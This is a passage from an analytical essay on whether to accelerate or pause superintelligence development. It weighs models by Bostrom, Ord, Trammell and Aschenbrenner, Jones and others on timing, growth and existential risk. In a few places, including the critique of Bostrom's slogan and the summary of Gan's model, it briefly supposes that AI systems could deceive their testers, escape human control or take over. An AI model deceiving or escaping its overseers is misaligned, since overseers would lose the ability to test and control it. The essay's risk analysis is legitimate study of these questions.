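Hurrying through the first stage can also be worthwhile, because it brings the windfall sooner. Bostrom sums up this strategy of building quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would otherwise be ten years away and the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best plan is to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years.

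The slogan depends on the windfall, which is plausible, but he assumes it without evidence. He also counts the danger only at launch. If a system could deceive its testers or escape from them, building it early would bring that danger forward too, and the period before launch would not be a safe time to pause.

Nobody is likely to know the risk exactly, so Bostrom tries a version in which it could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent and a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by 14 months and lowers the risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points. People do better in both cases, so deciding in advance how to respond to evidence is more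 useful than choosing a date. Bostrom says this works only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because the people in charge might keep finding reasons to delay the launch.

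The risk of these failures depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses its head start for extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead, far less than the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in his model. A government ban could last longer, but it could also push the work towards the military. An international ban might avoid that, but it would need tight enforcement, which would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban outlived its purpose. He is more open to a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the main computing centres are idle.

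### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom does not say that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He told one reader that the first model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy under its assumptions. He adopts the person-affecting standard for the sake of analysis, and writes that his results don't support any particular policy on their own. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had also planned to cover the impersonal standard, but left it for future work that "might never get done". The paper's wording is sometimes less careful. Its abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", and the table that contains the 97 per cent figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

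In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work on AI risk, thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom promote speed and then, if challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He holds Bostrom responsible for studying this view first and leaving future generations for later. A philosopher does nothing wrong by working out the consequences of a view he doesn't fully hold, and Bostrom did much the same with utilitarianism in 2003. But people repeat slogans more than they repeat disclaimers. When Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted on LessWrong that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

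Kulveit's main objection is that the models leave out most of what living people care about, including their children's happiness, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that AI could help people understand the world, which is already full of devices that most of us can't explain. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

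That last answer concedes too much to the models. People who exist now wish for humanity to continue, and nothing obvious cancels out that wish. A person-affecting standard that counted people's preferences, as well as the length and quality of their lives, would have to include it. Even a modest concern of this kind makes a big difference to how long people could wait. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its remaining level each year. In the simplest timing model, it is best to launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at 16 per cent.

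Another LessWrong reader illustrated the same problem with a comparison. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die, so the first model doesn't distinguish between a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could rebuild, which Parfit thought made an enormous difference. Bostrom answered that holding a lottery to decide whom to kill may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, and that the plan would treat people very unequally. Those are fair reasons to think the plan worse than the gamble, but they don't explain why it should make no difference whether anyone survives.

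Consent raises a separate problem. A surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's agreement. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his exchange with Kulveit, Bostrom said that one can study the trade-offs to inform a choice without deciding who should make it. He also expected that the processes that settle the matter would not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". He may well be right about that, but it doesn't justify proceeding without asking. Consent matters all the more because the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old have such different interests that no calculation for the average person can represent both.

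The models also largely assume the benefits. Häggström doesn't object, since he thinks the prospects for radical life extension would be excellent if people built a superintelligence that shared their goals. Several LessWrong commenters did object, and one asked why everyone would receive the treatment. If only one person in ten received it and the rest lived another 40 years as before, the limit in the first model would fall from 97 to 77 per cent, or to 25 per cent if only one in a hundred received it. Others pointed out that a failed launch in these models leads only to death, while some outcomes, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, are worse than death.

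Commenters also complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that anti-ageing medicine will arrive without superintelligence, though he does calculate how it would change the best length for a pause. If a system were ready today with a 50 per cent risk, and ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to the level he hopes for, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a lower discount rate. Better medicine would make superintelligence less urgent, so anyone who wants to save people now alive has a reason to fund ageing research, whatever they think about AI.

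### Speed without the far future

This argument avoids the hardest objections to Bostrom's earlier one because it doesn't multiply tiny probabilities by 10<sup>30</sup> people or assume that creating happy lives is good. It is also a more precise version of Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths, because it counts the lives that AI might end as well.

Some accelerationists who argue from the interests of living people would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. They often add that AI becomes safer through use, or that machines could carry civilization on after us, but the trade-off doesn't depend on either claim. Lowering the risk by ten points would save 820 million expected lives among people now alive, while about 62 million people die in a year. Lowering it by one point would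 save 82 million, while some 620 million people would die in ten years at today's rate. Even if superintelligence ended all those deaths the moment it arrived, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about three-quarters of a point. New treatments would probably take years to test and distribute, so even smaller reductions in risk could justify waiting.

By this rough count, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months, compared with 10 million years under the impersonal standard. People who agree on every fact can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a ten-year pause if they apply different standards.

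An accelerationist who argues from the interests of people now alive cannot also count the billions of years ahead as a reason against delay. The argument also doesn't support going as fast as possible, since even in Bostrom's models it is best to wait several years when the risk is high and research is progressing.

Many people will want to give some weight to both standards. They can't just add the two together, because the number of people in the far future would outweigh everything else. In his replies, Bostrom suggested treating the person-affecting view as one group in a "moral parliament", where delegates for rival moral theories bargain and none can outvote the rest merely by citing larger numbers. Delegates for future generations would accept almost any delay that made the launch safer, while delegates for people now alive would resist waiting for decades. Both groups could probably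 agree to a pause of a year or two once the system existed and researchers could test it.

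## Whether reaching the future sooner makes it better

Accelerationists who appeal to the far future assume that reaching it sooner makes it better, but getting there sooner might only make the same things happen earlier. Toby Ord, who put safety ahead of speed in *The Precipice*, argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that whether advancing progress adds value depends on what eventually ends humanity.

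### A year ahead of schedule

Ord pictures history as a curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve is the value that humanity achieves per year. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter for Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), writes it as:

*V* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*τ*</sup> *v*(*t*) d*t*

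Here *v*(*t*) is the value per year at time *t*, and *τ* is the time at which humanity ends. Readers can use any idea of value, so long as the value occurs at particular times and can be added up across them. A utilitarian could use happiness minus suffering, and Verdon could use the energy that civilization captures. Ord doesn't discount later years, and he leaves rights out of the calculation.

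Suppose that a burst of progress puts everything a year ahead of schedule, including science, the economy, population and morals. On a graph of how well humanity is doing over time, the whole curve would shift one year to the left. If life is generally getting better, people at most later dates will be better off than they would have been. The usual economic argument for progress is based on this gain and doesn't cover humanity's eventual end. Ord asks whether that end would also come a year sooner.

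To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose humanity has only six years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 in turn.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| A year ahead, end a year earlier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | – | 19 |

If the end date is fixed, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gets an extra year worth 5. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity skips the same year without gaining another. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

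For a head start of *d* years, where *d* is small, the results are roughly:

- fixed end: gain = (*v*<sub>end</sub> − *v*<sub>now</sub>) × *d*
- moving end: gain = −*v*<sub>now</sub> × *d*

The ups and downs in between make no difference. If faster progress also brings the end forward, the loss is also small by the standards of the far future. If a technology is certain to kill everyone soon after it arrives, building it a year early loses one year of value at today's level. Hurrying would do far more harm if it made the disaster more likely.

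For anyone who thinks the world now contains more bad than good, perhaps because of the suffering of farmed animals, *v*<sub>now</sub> is negative and skipping a year is an improvement.

Ord thinks economists missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always more to come, however far the curve moves. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year's people receive what the next year's would have had and the debt never falls due. In other models, which discount the future, faster progress can look good even when it shortens history, but only because the people at the end count for so little.

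### What might bring the end

Some events that could end humanity would come at the same time however fast technology advances. Better computers won't make the Sun burn out sooner, or bring forward an asteroid strike or a supervolcanic eruption. If humanity lasts until one of these events ends it, progressing sooner is worthwhile. Better technology might also prevent the disaster, but that would be a different kind of benefit, because it would make the future longer.

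Other ends to humanity would come sooner if progress came sooner. Ord's examples are nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. Extinction through superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, would also belong in this group, since it would follow the invention of superintelligence whenever that happened.

Cosmic limits don't always favour an early start. Starlight that nobody captures is gone, which is why Bostrom found delay so wasteful. But a civilization might live mainly on stocks of matter and fuel, which would still be available later. Ord mentions a suggestion that an advanced civilization would gather resources and then wait a very long time, until it could use energy more efficiently. It would still need to reach distant resources before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach, but starting a year earlier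 would add much less than Bostrom's figures imply.

Nobody knows which kind of end is coming, so the two results have to be combined. Let *q* be the chance that the end date is fixed. The expected gain from a one-year head start is then:

*q* × *v*<sub>end</sub> − *v*<sub>now</sub>

A head start is good on average if *q* is greater than *v*<sub>now</sub>/*v*<sub>end</sub>. In the six-year example, speeding up breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of a fixed end. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, it breaks even at 10 per cent. Ord makes this last calculation and calls it a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

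Accelerationists could take this argument much further. Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10<sup>23</sup> people in the supercluster is about 12 trillion times the present population. If value rises in line with population, speed is worthwhile even if humanity has only one chance in 12 trillion of growing to that size and then meeting a fixed end. This is a good answer to the worry that progress may do no lasting good, but it is as open to the charge of fanaticism as Bostrom's case for safety is.

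Ord calls himself an optimist and an advocate for progress, and he says his analysis doesn't directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stagnation. Verdon's "grow or die" could therefore be true even if a year's head start were worthless. Ord also considers the view that the world is more stable when the economy grows steadily at 3 to 5 per cent a year. That would be a reason to raise growth from 2 per cent, but it might also be a reason not to go above 5.

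### Changing the speed or the direction

In his 2013 philosophy dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead argues that what matters most is the general path our descendants follow over the coming millions of years and beyond. He distinguishes speeding up development from a "trajectory change", which alters where civilization is going. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have later, so Edison mostly gave people electric light sooner. But the men who wrote the United States Constitution could easily have produced a different document, and the one they wrote has been hard to change since. Extinction is the extreme case of a trajectory change.

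*Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three tests for a trajectory change. Its effects must last, it must not have been inevitable, and it must matter morally. Faster progress often fails the second test.

Ord's formulas show how much the distinction matters. Suppose the average future year and the final year are both ten times as good as this one, and humanity is already likely to survive the near future. The table gives the value of four changes, measured in years as good as this one.

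| Change | If the future lasts a million years | If it lasts a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a year ahead, fixed end | +9 | +9 |
| Everything a year ahead, end a year earlier | −1 | −1 |
| Every future year better by one part in a million | +10 | +10,000 |
| Chance of survival higher by one in a million | +10 | +10,000 |

The value of a safer or better future grows with how long that future lasts, but the value of a head start does not. This agrees with Bostrom's comparison between delay and extinction, and extends it to improvements unrelated to survival. A one-year head start for everything would also be very hard to achieve. Ord guesses that it might take something like a year's work from everyone alive, and he expects even unusually good opportunities to gain only days.

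Inventions rarely make a permanent difference, though, because someone else would usually have come up with them later. Farming greatly sped up human progress, but it began independently in at least five parts of the world, so introducing it earlier would only have brought that progress forward. Ord thinks the phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a lasting acceleration, since people seem to have invented it only once.

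Advanced AI looks much more like farming. Several companies in more than one country are racing to build it, so if one stopped, another would probably build it a little later. Even if AI permanently raises the rate of progress, someone who hastens it by a year can take credit only for that year.

Ord considers moving all of civilization forward together, whereas e/acc mainly wants faster AI, so neither of his results applies directly. Moving AI ahead of everything else could change the direction of history for better or worse. Ord calls this "differential progress" and is open to it. But he points out that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. He suspects that science, technology and the economy may be among the harmful parts, since they made nuclear weapons and climate change possible,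 and that we should perhaps speed up moral and institutional progress.

Some e/acc arguments are about direction, such as Verdon's warning about concentrated control of AI. If that control could last indefinitely, preventing it would be a trajectory change of enormous value. This is a reason to spread AI widely, but it supports developing AI faster only if speed makes concentration less likely. A long race might just as easily concentrate control by leaving one competitor far ahead.

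### Why a higher growth rate is a temporary gain

Because growth compounds, as Cowen stresses, a permanently higher growth rate seems to offer more than a head start. But growth can't compound forever. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing at 2 per cent a year. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

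Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that quality of life can keep rising without using more material, since a better song, for example, needs no more atoms than a worse one. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky (2021) replied that such growth is still very unlikely to last 8,200 years, because getting that much value out of each atom would take unimaginable changes, perhaps including a redesign of human experience.

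Faster growth would only bring the limit closer. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year could keep growing at that rate for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20 years.

Suppose that the economy can never exceed 1,000 times its present size. It would reach that ceiling in 349 years at 2 per cent growth a year, and in 234 years at 3 per cent. At that point the faster economy would be almost ten times as large as the slower one, an enormous benefit to the people alive then. The slower economy would catch up over the next 115 years, and the two would be the same size from then on. If value rises in line with the size of the economy, the whole gain from faster growth is worth just under 100 years at the ceiling, or about one part in 10,000 of a million-year future.

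The gain therefore goes entirely to people who live while progress is still under way. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes much the same point. He thinks society greatly underestimates how much economic and technological progress would benefit the next few generations. But he expects our distant descendants to live when progress is more or less complete, and he doubts that faster progress now will make them better off. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant, and later events would have happened 100 years sooner.

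If growth includes settling other galaxies, it might still continue for millions or billions of years before reaching a limit. The people who benefited from a head start would then vastly outnumber everyone alive today, so a limit to growth doesn't refute Bostrom's estimate of the loss from delay.

### Whether anyone can see that far ahead

All these calculations assume that people can predict how their choices will affect a future of millions or billions of years. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett says he thinks they can't. Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, favours faster AI because he expects it to benefit people alive today. He points out that researchers who have studied housing policy closely still disagree about what a given policy will do over twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would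 support a ruinous war because someone had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years, and Barnett sees no good reason to treat AI differently.

He directs this argument at people who want to delay AI, but it counts equally against the claim that delay wastes trillions of future lives every second. His own case avoids the problem because he bases it on the near term. He is less consistent about history. He sees no reason to think humanity would have been better off in the long run if Britain had industrialised much more cautiously. But by his own standard, there is also little reason to think humanity would have been worse off in the very long run.

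Charlie Guthmann, a reader of the essay, replied that it depends on what one is trying to predict. If someone had been asked five million years ago how the arrival of humans would affect chimpanzees, they couldn't have foreseen the details. But they might have guessed that humans would become dominant, and perhaps that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness". James Lenman, who made the term familiar in 2000, imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. The act looks obviously good, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Since almost any act changes which people are later born, its unforeseeable consequences may be far larger than the foreseeable ones.

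Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, later argued that this kind of cluelessness is often harmless. Helping someone across the road could cause a future tyrant to be born or prevent one, but you have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation. Cluelessness is a serious problem when there are reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Faster AI raises this problem because it might help democracies stay ahead of dictatorships, or it might give dictators perfect surveillance. We can't assume that these effects cancel out, and we don't know which is larger.

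A related doubt is that most effects wash out, fading until the world is much as it would have been anyway. Suppose an improvement has a 1 per cent chance each year of disappearing. It will last about 100 years on average and has only a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000 years, so the remaining billion years hardly matter. But if the improvement has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being permanent, that chance alone is worth 1,000 years of benefit in a future of a million years. The argument for the far future then depends on the possibility that a few effects never fade.

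Longtermists reply that the effects of extinction wouldn't fade over time. Ord gives three reasons why the effects of an existential catastrophe would last: it could happen in our time, humanity couldn't recover from it, and people could prevent it by acting together. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) look more generally for states that persist for a very long time once the world enters them. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* explains that a person can help bring about or avoid such a state without predicting what will happen millions of years later.

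Institutions might also last indefinitely. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that values, institutions and the division of resources could become fixed this century and shape civilization from then on. Such permanence is more speculative than that of extinction, since no government or moral code has yet lasted even 10,000 years. A world government that used AI to enforce its rules might last much longer than any human regime, but no such government has existed.

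Barnett answers that preventing an AI takeover might not secure human control permanently. If people would lose control later anyway, prevention gains only the time in between, which may be very short on a cosmic scale. David Denkenberger, who argued with him beneath the essay, thought that people probably would lose control eventually but objected that Barnett treated this as certain. If preventing a takeover now gives human control a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, it adds 10 million expected years of human control, though this figure doesn't measure how good those years would be compared with a future under AI.

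Denkenberger has the stronger argument, because Barnett would need to be almost certain that every attempt to keep control will fail. But knowing whether a particular pause or burst of investment would make extinction less likely still requires predicting what AI developers and governments will do over the next few decades, about as far ahead as experts on housing policy try to predict.

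## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

Reaching the future a year sooner may add little to its value, so accelerationists have a better argument if speed also makes humanity more likely to reach it. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doesn't think stagnation or slowing down is "actually an option", partly because people cooperate more when the economy is growing than when they have to divide up a shrinking one. *AI acceleration*, an article in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, ends by suggesting that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all".

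### Why standing still is dangerous

Even a small yearly background risk makes disaster almost certain in the end. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. A world that froze its technology today would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer diseases, so it would eventually suffer a disaster.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, developed the best-known argument that growth makes the world safer. They first assume that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. For example, if humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and this takes 100 years at today's pace, it has an 82 per cent chance of getting through. At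 twice the pace, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 90 per cent.

Faster progress lowers the total risk if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, disaster is certain at any speed, so moving faster can't make it more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to an earlier level of technology would be no better than stopping progress. The world of 1924 may have been safer than ours, but people sent back to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

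Aschenbrenner's article *The Risks of Stagnation*, based on an earlier version of the work, concludes that "it is growth that leads to safety". The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* is more careful. It agrees that halting technological progress would not stop the dangers from technology, but says progress could still be the more dangerous choice in any given case.

### How wealth could buy safety

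Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the danger might pass. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they become willing to pay for safety. Many economists think pollution follows a Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once its people can afford clean air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect existential risk to follow a similar curve.

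In their model, *A* is the most that society could consume, and it grows with technology. Society actually consumes a share *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by banning risky methods or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The yearly risk is:

*δ* = *k* × *A*<sup>*α*</sup> × *x*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *k*, *α* and *β* are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk if *x* stays the same, and a smaller *x* lowers it. A planner chooses *x* each year to give people the best lives on average, and may care fairly little about the distant future.

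In their example, technology grows by 2 per cent a year from 1949. The planner gives up nothing for safety until about 2049, so the risk keeps rising, from 0.1 per cent a year today to about 0.16 per cent. After that it falls, and the chance that humanity never destroys itself is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap that put all technology ten years ahead would raise this chance by 0.7 percentage points, but it would do more harm than good if it also added one percentage point to the risk from AI.

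The result depends on several conditions:

1. Extra consumption must lose its value quickly. Economists measure this with a number, *γ*. When income doubles, the value of another dollar falls by a factor of 2<sup>*γ*</sup>. In this model humanity can survive in the long run only if *γ* is above 1, though many economists think it is.
2. Safety must be affordable, which here means that *β* is larger than *α*. A society that held its consumption steady and spent all its growth on safety would then become safer.
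3. Governments must spend roughly as much on safety as their citizens would want if they understood the danger.
4. Technology must advance across the board. If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on their own timetable, faster progress can turn a world that might have survived into one that certainly won't.
5. Growth must continue without limit.

The third condition looks doubtful. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, a commenter pointed out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may do so however rich they become. The United States is far richer than it was in 1949 but still has thousands of nuclear warheads.

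The last condition conflicts with the limits to growth that Karnofsky describes. Suppose technology stops at 1,000 times its present level. With the parameters from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, society would by then give up 98 per cent of its possible consumption for safety, and people would still consume about 20 times as much as they do now. But a risk of about 0.04 per cent a year would remain, so humanity would last about 2,400 years on average. Wealth alone would make the world safer than it is today, but not safe enough for humanity to last millions of years.

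Growth helps in this model because it brings forward the day when regulation becomes severe, and accelerationists have to accept that reason too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if Andreessen thinks society should never give up much consumption for safety, their paper gives him no support.

### Whether the model covers superintelligence

Faster, Please! compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a slow climber spends longer on each one. But some risks come from moving to a new stage of technology rather than from staying at one, and faster progress doesn't make those risks smaller. The danger from creating superintelligence is mostly of this kind.

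Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress, *s*, raised to a power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, speed does not change the total risk unless policy changes. For example, two experiments that each have a 1 per cent chance of ending the world pose the same total risk whether scientists run them together or ten years apart. Faster progress raises the total risk if *ζ* is above 1, perhaps because overworked researchers make more mistakes, and lowers it if *ζ* is below 1.

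Once society is spending on safety, *ζ* can be well above 1 before faster progress does harm, because one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses is one such measure, whereas protective equipment is needed in every laboratory. But in their example society doesn't start spending on safety until about 2049, so until then faster progress would be harmful whenever *ζ* is above 1. They call the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous and say that this part of the paper is far from a thorough study.

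In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the revision, concludes from it that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the post also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation that if running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, there can be a best speed, beyond which going faster adds risk.

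Their main argument hardly applies to a superintelligence that arrives within a decade or so. People would not become much richer in the meantime, and most of the wealth that might pay for safety would come from superintelligence itself, after the most dangerous moment had passed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also classes the model as one for an economy "with humans still in charge", a condition that a failed transition would end. Aschenbrenner himself doesn't seem to think that faster AI progress is always safer. According to Faster, Please!, he warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that racing through an intelligence explosion would create extreme risks.

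The transition would probably involve both kinds of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats the best human experts at almost everything. In its model, each new advance carries some risk, and so does each month in which people use a powerful AI system that might escape their control. Gan uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed the period would last 18 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 75 per cent.

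In one scenario, a rule reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, which stretches the period to 30 months. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous AI models. In ten versions of the model where the research works, similar rules lower the chance by between 15 and 71 points. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computers moved to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. These figures are guesses, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. They do show that a slowdown can backfire, as accelerationists argue, though in this model the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain.

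### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. He starts with an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone.

Americans' choices about risk suggest that they value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1 per cent chance of death is therefore about as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, so an AI that carries this risk is worth running if it brings growth of 10 per cent. As people get richer, they value life more highly compared with consumption. Once they value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year, they should switch the AI off.

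How soon people should stop the AI depends on *γ*. If it is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have faced a 4 per cent total risk of extinction. If the AI's yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never switch it on, because the risk is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption.

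The risk in Jones's second model occurs once, when people adopt AI, so it is closer to the transition risk in this dispute. Jones tries two growth rates, and in half of the cases he also assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
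|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. If a year of life today is worth 6, infinite consumption could raise its value to no more than 7, and ordinary growth would provide much of that increase anyway. This is a serious problem for Andreessen's hope of endless abundance. People who already live comfortably should not risk much for it, though Jones notes that the very poor could reasonably risk more.

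Longer lives make a much greater difference because, like avoiding extinction, they give people more years of life, and a person's second century needn't be worth less than the first. The case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends mostly on medicine, as it does in Bostrom's models for people now alive.

Another of Jones's results seems to help accelerationists who care about the far future. When he gives later generations much more weight, the highest acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises above 90 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation gains too. This result depends on the assumptions that people must adopt AI now or never and that lives will never get longer without it. If people could have the same medicine a century later at a lower risk, only the generations in between would lose by waiting. Jones accepts that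 it may be best to delay AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model, and a later correction to the code showed that in some cases a pause is the best choice.

### When to stop waiting

A simple timing model shows the trade-off between background risk and transition risk. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. As in Bostrom's timing models, research lowers the risk of launching superintelligence, *r*, by a fraction *g* of its current level each year. Until a successful launch, people also face an annual background risk, *b*.

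If they wait one more year, the launch becomes safer by *g* × *r*. But there is a chance *b* that disaster strikes first, which wastes the 1 − *r* chance that a launch would have gone well. The two effects balance when:

*r* = *b* / (*b* + *g*)

It is better to wait if the risk is above that level and to launch if it is below. If *g* is 5 per cent and *b* is 0.1 per cent, the level is about 2 per cent. A risk that starts at 10 per cent takes about 33 years to fall to that level, and waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 95 per cent.

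Ord's estimates imply a chance of about 7 per cent this century of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. That is slightly less than 0.1 per cent a year, so 0.1 per cent is a reasonable guess at the annual background risk. But someone who counts only people now alive has to include their ordinary deaths in *b*. Bostrom's simplified death rate of 2.5 per cent a year raises the level to 33 per cent, so a 10 per cent risk isn't worth waiting to reduce.

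| Yearly background risk | Launch once AI risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (upper limit for natural disasters) | 0.02% | 124 years | 156 years |
| 0.1% (existential risks other than AI) | 2% | 33 years | 65 years |
| 0.76% (share of people who actually die each year) | 13% | none | 27 years |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's simplified death rate) | 33% | none | 8 years |

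At a starting risk of 10 per cent, whether to wait or launch at once therefore depends only on the moral standard chosen. At 50 per cent, both standards favour waiting, but for different lengths of time.

An accelerationist who cares about the far future can still use the model by arguing that *b* is higher than it looks. McAleese (*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, 2022) notes that a delay would leave humanity to face other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, without a friendly superintelligence to protect it. This is a good reason to doubt that *b* will stay at 0.1 per cent, but *b* would have to be at least 0.56 per cent a year, or more than 40 per cent a century, to justify an immediate launch at a 10 per cent risk. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and that each year of research would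 remove about one percentage point. If those guesses are right, waiting another year lowers the total risk as long as that year adds less than one percentage point of other risk.

A government's interests may differ from those of humanity as a whole. If its leaders think they have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a war that superintelligence would let them win, they have a selfish reason to launch the superintelligence at any risk below 17 per cent.

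The model also assumes that *g* stays the same for decades, and nobody knows its value. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that doesn't require knowing it. In their model, people learn about a technology by using it more widely and by letting time pass, but they can't undo what they have already built. The company in charge may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology can expand in each period, and raising the cap or holding it back as evidence comes in. A company that chooses to expand more slowly than the cap allows does no harm, since it probably knows something worrying.

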